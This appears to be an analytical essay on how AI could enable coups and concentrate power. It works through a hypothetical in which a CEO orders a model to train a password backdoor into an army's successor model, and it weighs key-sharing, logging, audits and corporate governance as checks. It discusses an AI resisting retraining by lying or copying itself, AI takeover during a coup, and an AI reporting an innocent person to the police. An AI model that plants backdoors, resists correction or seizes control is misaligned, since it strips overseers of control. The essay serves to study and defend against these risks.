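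A head of state could probably seize power with much less capable AI than a company would need. People of ordinary intelligence have staged many successful coups, so a large force of obedient systems at about human level might be enough for someone who already runs a government. A company would need far more capable AI to overpower the United States from outside its government.

L may also be low. In July 2026, OpenAI could not reliably steer agents that were far from superintelligent, although it could still stop them. Plotters would be in a worse position than a careful laboratory, because secrecy would leave them with few people to watch the system and they would have to give it weapons or wide access before it could help them. An attempted coup might therefore leave the AI in charge instead of the plotters.

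Developers could also cross the range quickly. If it covered two years of progress at the old pace, and progress became ten times faster, crossing it would take about ten weeks. But a coup can take only days, and a ruler who had defeated every rival would no longer be in a race and could stop developing more capable AI. Aguirre's claim that the first developer would soon lose control is therefore less convincing if the developer stops before reaching superintelligence. The ruler would still have to know where L was, and a system might obey until it was strong enough to resist.

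A range of dangerous but obedient AI systems probably exists for people who already control a state. The evidence that one exists for a company is much weaker, because that depends on how fast the company's lead would grow and whether the government would intervene.

### An unlawful order from a legitimate chief executive

Suppose an AI company's chief executive, properly appointed by the board, tells the company's best internal model to alter its successor's training so that the new model will obey anyone who gives a secret password. The army has agreed to buy the successor. The order is unlawful, but it comes from the person who normally directs the company's work.

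With human engineers, the plan might need the help of 20 people. If each had a 10% chance of refusing or telling somebody, the chance that all of them cooperated would be 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. The true figure could be higher, because people follow each other's example and the executive could hide the purpose from most of them. If a model that always obeys the chief executive did the work instead, the chance of cooperation would be 100%.

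A model that refused would restore the check, but it would also be less subject to human direction. People would then rely on its judgement of what the law requires, and that judgement could be poor. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported a murder suspect to the police without any evidence. A model that sees wrongdoing too readily might also refuse legitimate changes to its training, including the repair of a fault it doesn't consider a fault.

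If the model refused an order, the chief executive could tell staff to retrain it. If it resisted by lying about its values or copying itself elsewhere, people could no longer correct it. Staff also couldn't easily tell whether the model was misaligned, because a misaligned model could behave the same way and give the same reasons. If the model accepted retraining, the executive might have an obedient one within days. Refusal alone would then only delay the executive, unless retraining required someone else's consent.

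The best compromise is probably for the model to refuse the order openly, without deception, sabotage or resistance to shutdown, and for the company to ensure that its chief executive can't retrain the model alone. If the board has approved rules that also bind executives, the model is still following human direction when it refuses. But the whole board might support the order, or a new government might make it lawful, and the model would then have no rule under which to refuse.

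### Sharing authority over an AI system

#### Several keyholders

The most direct remedy is to require several people to approve any change to a model's training. Suppose three of five keyholders must agree, and each has a 20% chance of approving an abusive change. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three approve it is about 6%. If the chief executive chose all five, they might think alike, and the chance could be 20% or more.

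Any one keyholder should be able to order an emergency halt. If each of five keyholders is independently available 80% of the time, the chance that at least one can order a halt is 99.97%, but the chance that at least three can is only 94%. Requiring only one keyholder would mean the company has to accept some unnecessary halts.

#### Published rules of behaviour

Cotra proposes that governments require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them differently. If the rules are public, staff and customers can see what a model ought to refuse and notice when it doesn't. But publishing a rule doesn't show that the model follows it. Laws also differ between countries, and a leader who gains power legally may be able to change them.

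#### Outside audit

An outside auditor could check whether a company had trained its models as it claimed. Questioning a finished model would probably not reveal a secret password that had been trained into it. A password of 20 random letters would have 26<sup>20</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup>, possibilities. The auditor would have to examine the training data and records of who changed it, and perhaps the model's internal activity. Companies guard this information closely, so an audit they would accept might well miss the password.

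#### Limits on secret instructions

A company could also refuse to keep any version of a model that lacks the usual rules. It could log every instruction to its internal models, including those from executives, in a record that no single person can alter. In the example, anyone outside the executive's control who read the log would discover the order. Companies and armed forces have legitimate secrets, so that reader might have to be an inspector with a security clearance rather than a member of the public.

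Keys and logs would protect against the unlawful order more reliably than published rules or occasional audits, because they take effect before the new model reaches the army. An audit is still needed to confirm that nobody can bypass them.

#### Sharing access and decisions more widely

None of these measures would stop a company whose leaders all agreed to abuse their power. So Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend that developers share their most capable systems with several stakeholders, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's systems, a secret loyalty in one company's models would affect only that company's third.

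Cotra suggests going further by requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. This would prevent a company from keeping its best AI to itself, but it conflicts with careful release. Under Anthropic's experimental 14-day rule, a new model can do safety research before it does capability research. Cotra's rule would require Anthropic to sell that model as soon as the safety research began, when the company knew least about it. Selling only to approved buyers, such as governments and companies that defend critical infrastructure, would reduce the risk but leave more of the power with a few actors.

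*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. The assembly would have a better claim to speak for everyone than any company's board. But it would have no police or army, so governments would have to carry out its decisions. It also could not review daily instructions to a model. It seems best suited to setting the rules that keyholders and auditors apply.

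### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 shows how complicated shared authority can become. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of shares, of which the public can buy only Class A. These are the main holders of power:

| Who | What they can decide | What limits them |
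|---|---|---|
| The seven co-founders, through a single Class F share | They have 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including every director the trust doesn't choose | If most of them can't agree, the share follows the split in the public's votes. It lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through a single Class T share | It elects a majority of the board | The share gives it no right to profits, but its power has no expiry date |
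| Class A shareholders | They divide the other 49.9% of the vote | They generally can't change any result |

The founders' votes do not depend on how much of the company they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, and together they have roughly 1.7 billion. That is about 10% of the company, based on another block of 846.8 million shares that makes up about 5%. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote.

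Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's founders can overrule its trust if the employees join them, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. The trust looks like the main check on the founders because it chooses most of the directors and its trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, come from outside the company. Mowshowitz regards it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

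Small details of corporate governance can matter as much as the main design. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the company's board had seven seats before the share sale, and the trust could fill four of them. One of those four was vacant in early October, so the trust's three directors could have tied with the other three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have had the deciding vote. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders could not check how shareholders might remove the trust.

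If Anthropic's chief executive gave the unlawful order about the army's model, the directors could dismiss the chief executive, and the founders could vote against directors they had elected. Public shareholders could do little except sell their shares or sue. These steps take days or months, but a model can receive and carry out an order in minutes. The ownership structure would help only if the directors found out in time, which requires logs they can read, or if one of them held a key needed to change the model's training.

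Seven founders are harder to corrupt than one person, and while all seven remain, four must agree. But they are long-standing colleagues with similar interests, so their votes are probably far from independent. The structure does much more to protect Anthropic from shareholders who would put profit first than to protect everyone else from Anthropic's leaders.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

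In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began to argue in public about whether people should keep power over superintelligent AI. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard about a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. Ball said that insiders don't agree that this is good but "share the intuition that it is inevitable", and he urged the audience to reject that view, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus"* (2026). OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on 18 November, with a note that the views were Ball's own.

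Teslo (2026) had described a similar mood a week earlier in *Handing over humanity*. An employee of a large AI company said that rule by an AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed, and that it was better than everyone dying.

#### The accusation against Anthropic

Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The reasoning, similar to the case for self-driving cars, is that once an AI is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, refusing to let it decide could be irrational or even unethical.

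Mills also collected Amodei's own remarks. In February, Amodei had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. An essay he wrote in 2024 describes one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward, perhaps guided by human values. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

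Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against handing society over to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept such a handover. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and at a conference in November he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro reports. Elon Musk was more fatalistic. He repeated an old prediction that people would become like pet Labradors, though he has also backed technology to enhance the human brain.

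#### Amodei's reply

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*.

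Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei. Axios, which had published the original story, stood by it. The Straits Times pointed out that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Those remarks mostly concern particular kinds of decision, so they don't show that he wants AI to govern, though the one about distributing an economy's resources comes close to showing that.

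The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful for a single task but weaker for many at once. An AI that decides one claim for disability benefit is completing a task. If AI decides every claim, and officials no longer know how it weighs the evidence, it largely determines the policy, even though the legislature never voted to give it that power. People could passively lose control this way even if every company involved opposed a handover.

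#### OpenAI's statement and its critics

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As in Pachocki's proposal, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. One proposed measure is perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. A commentary with the same title (Downes, 2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if somebody can enforce the thresholds, but largely right if a company can raise its own limit whenever it likes.

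On 4 December, Mowshowitz argued that the companies know a handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. On this view, every alternative is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. He quotes an OpenAI employee, who writes as roon, saying that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations have tended to succeed by giving more of themselves to AI. Apollo Research, which studies AI risk, has made the more modest request that companies report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated.

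Mowshowitz's challenge is strongest against anyone who expects people to use a superintelligence to compete while still approving each of its decisions. It is weaker against a lasting limit on AI capability, which would let people avoid handing over control, but rivals would have to accept the limit too.

The executives agree more than the dispute suggests, since they all say people should remain in control and all sell systems that take over more human work. They emphasize different ways to keep power from concentrating. Amodei appeals to democratic processes, while OpenAI's statement also cites competition. An elected leader could still use AI to escape the next election, and competition leaves each company less time for safety. Neither safeguard alone would stop a chief executive from secretly changing the army's model, because voters and competitors would not know about the change.
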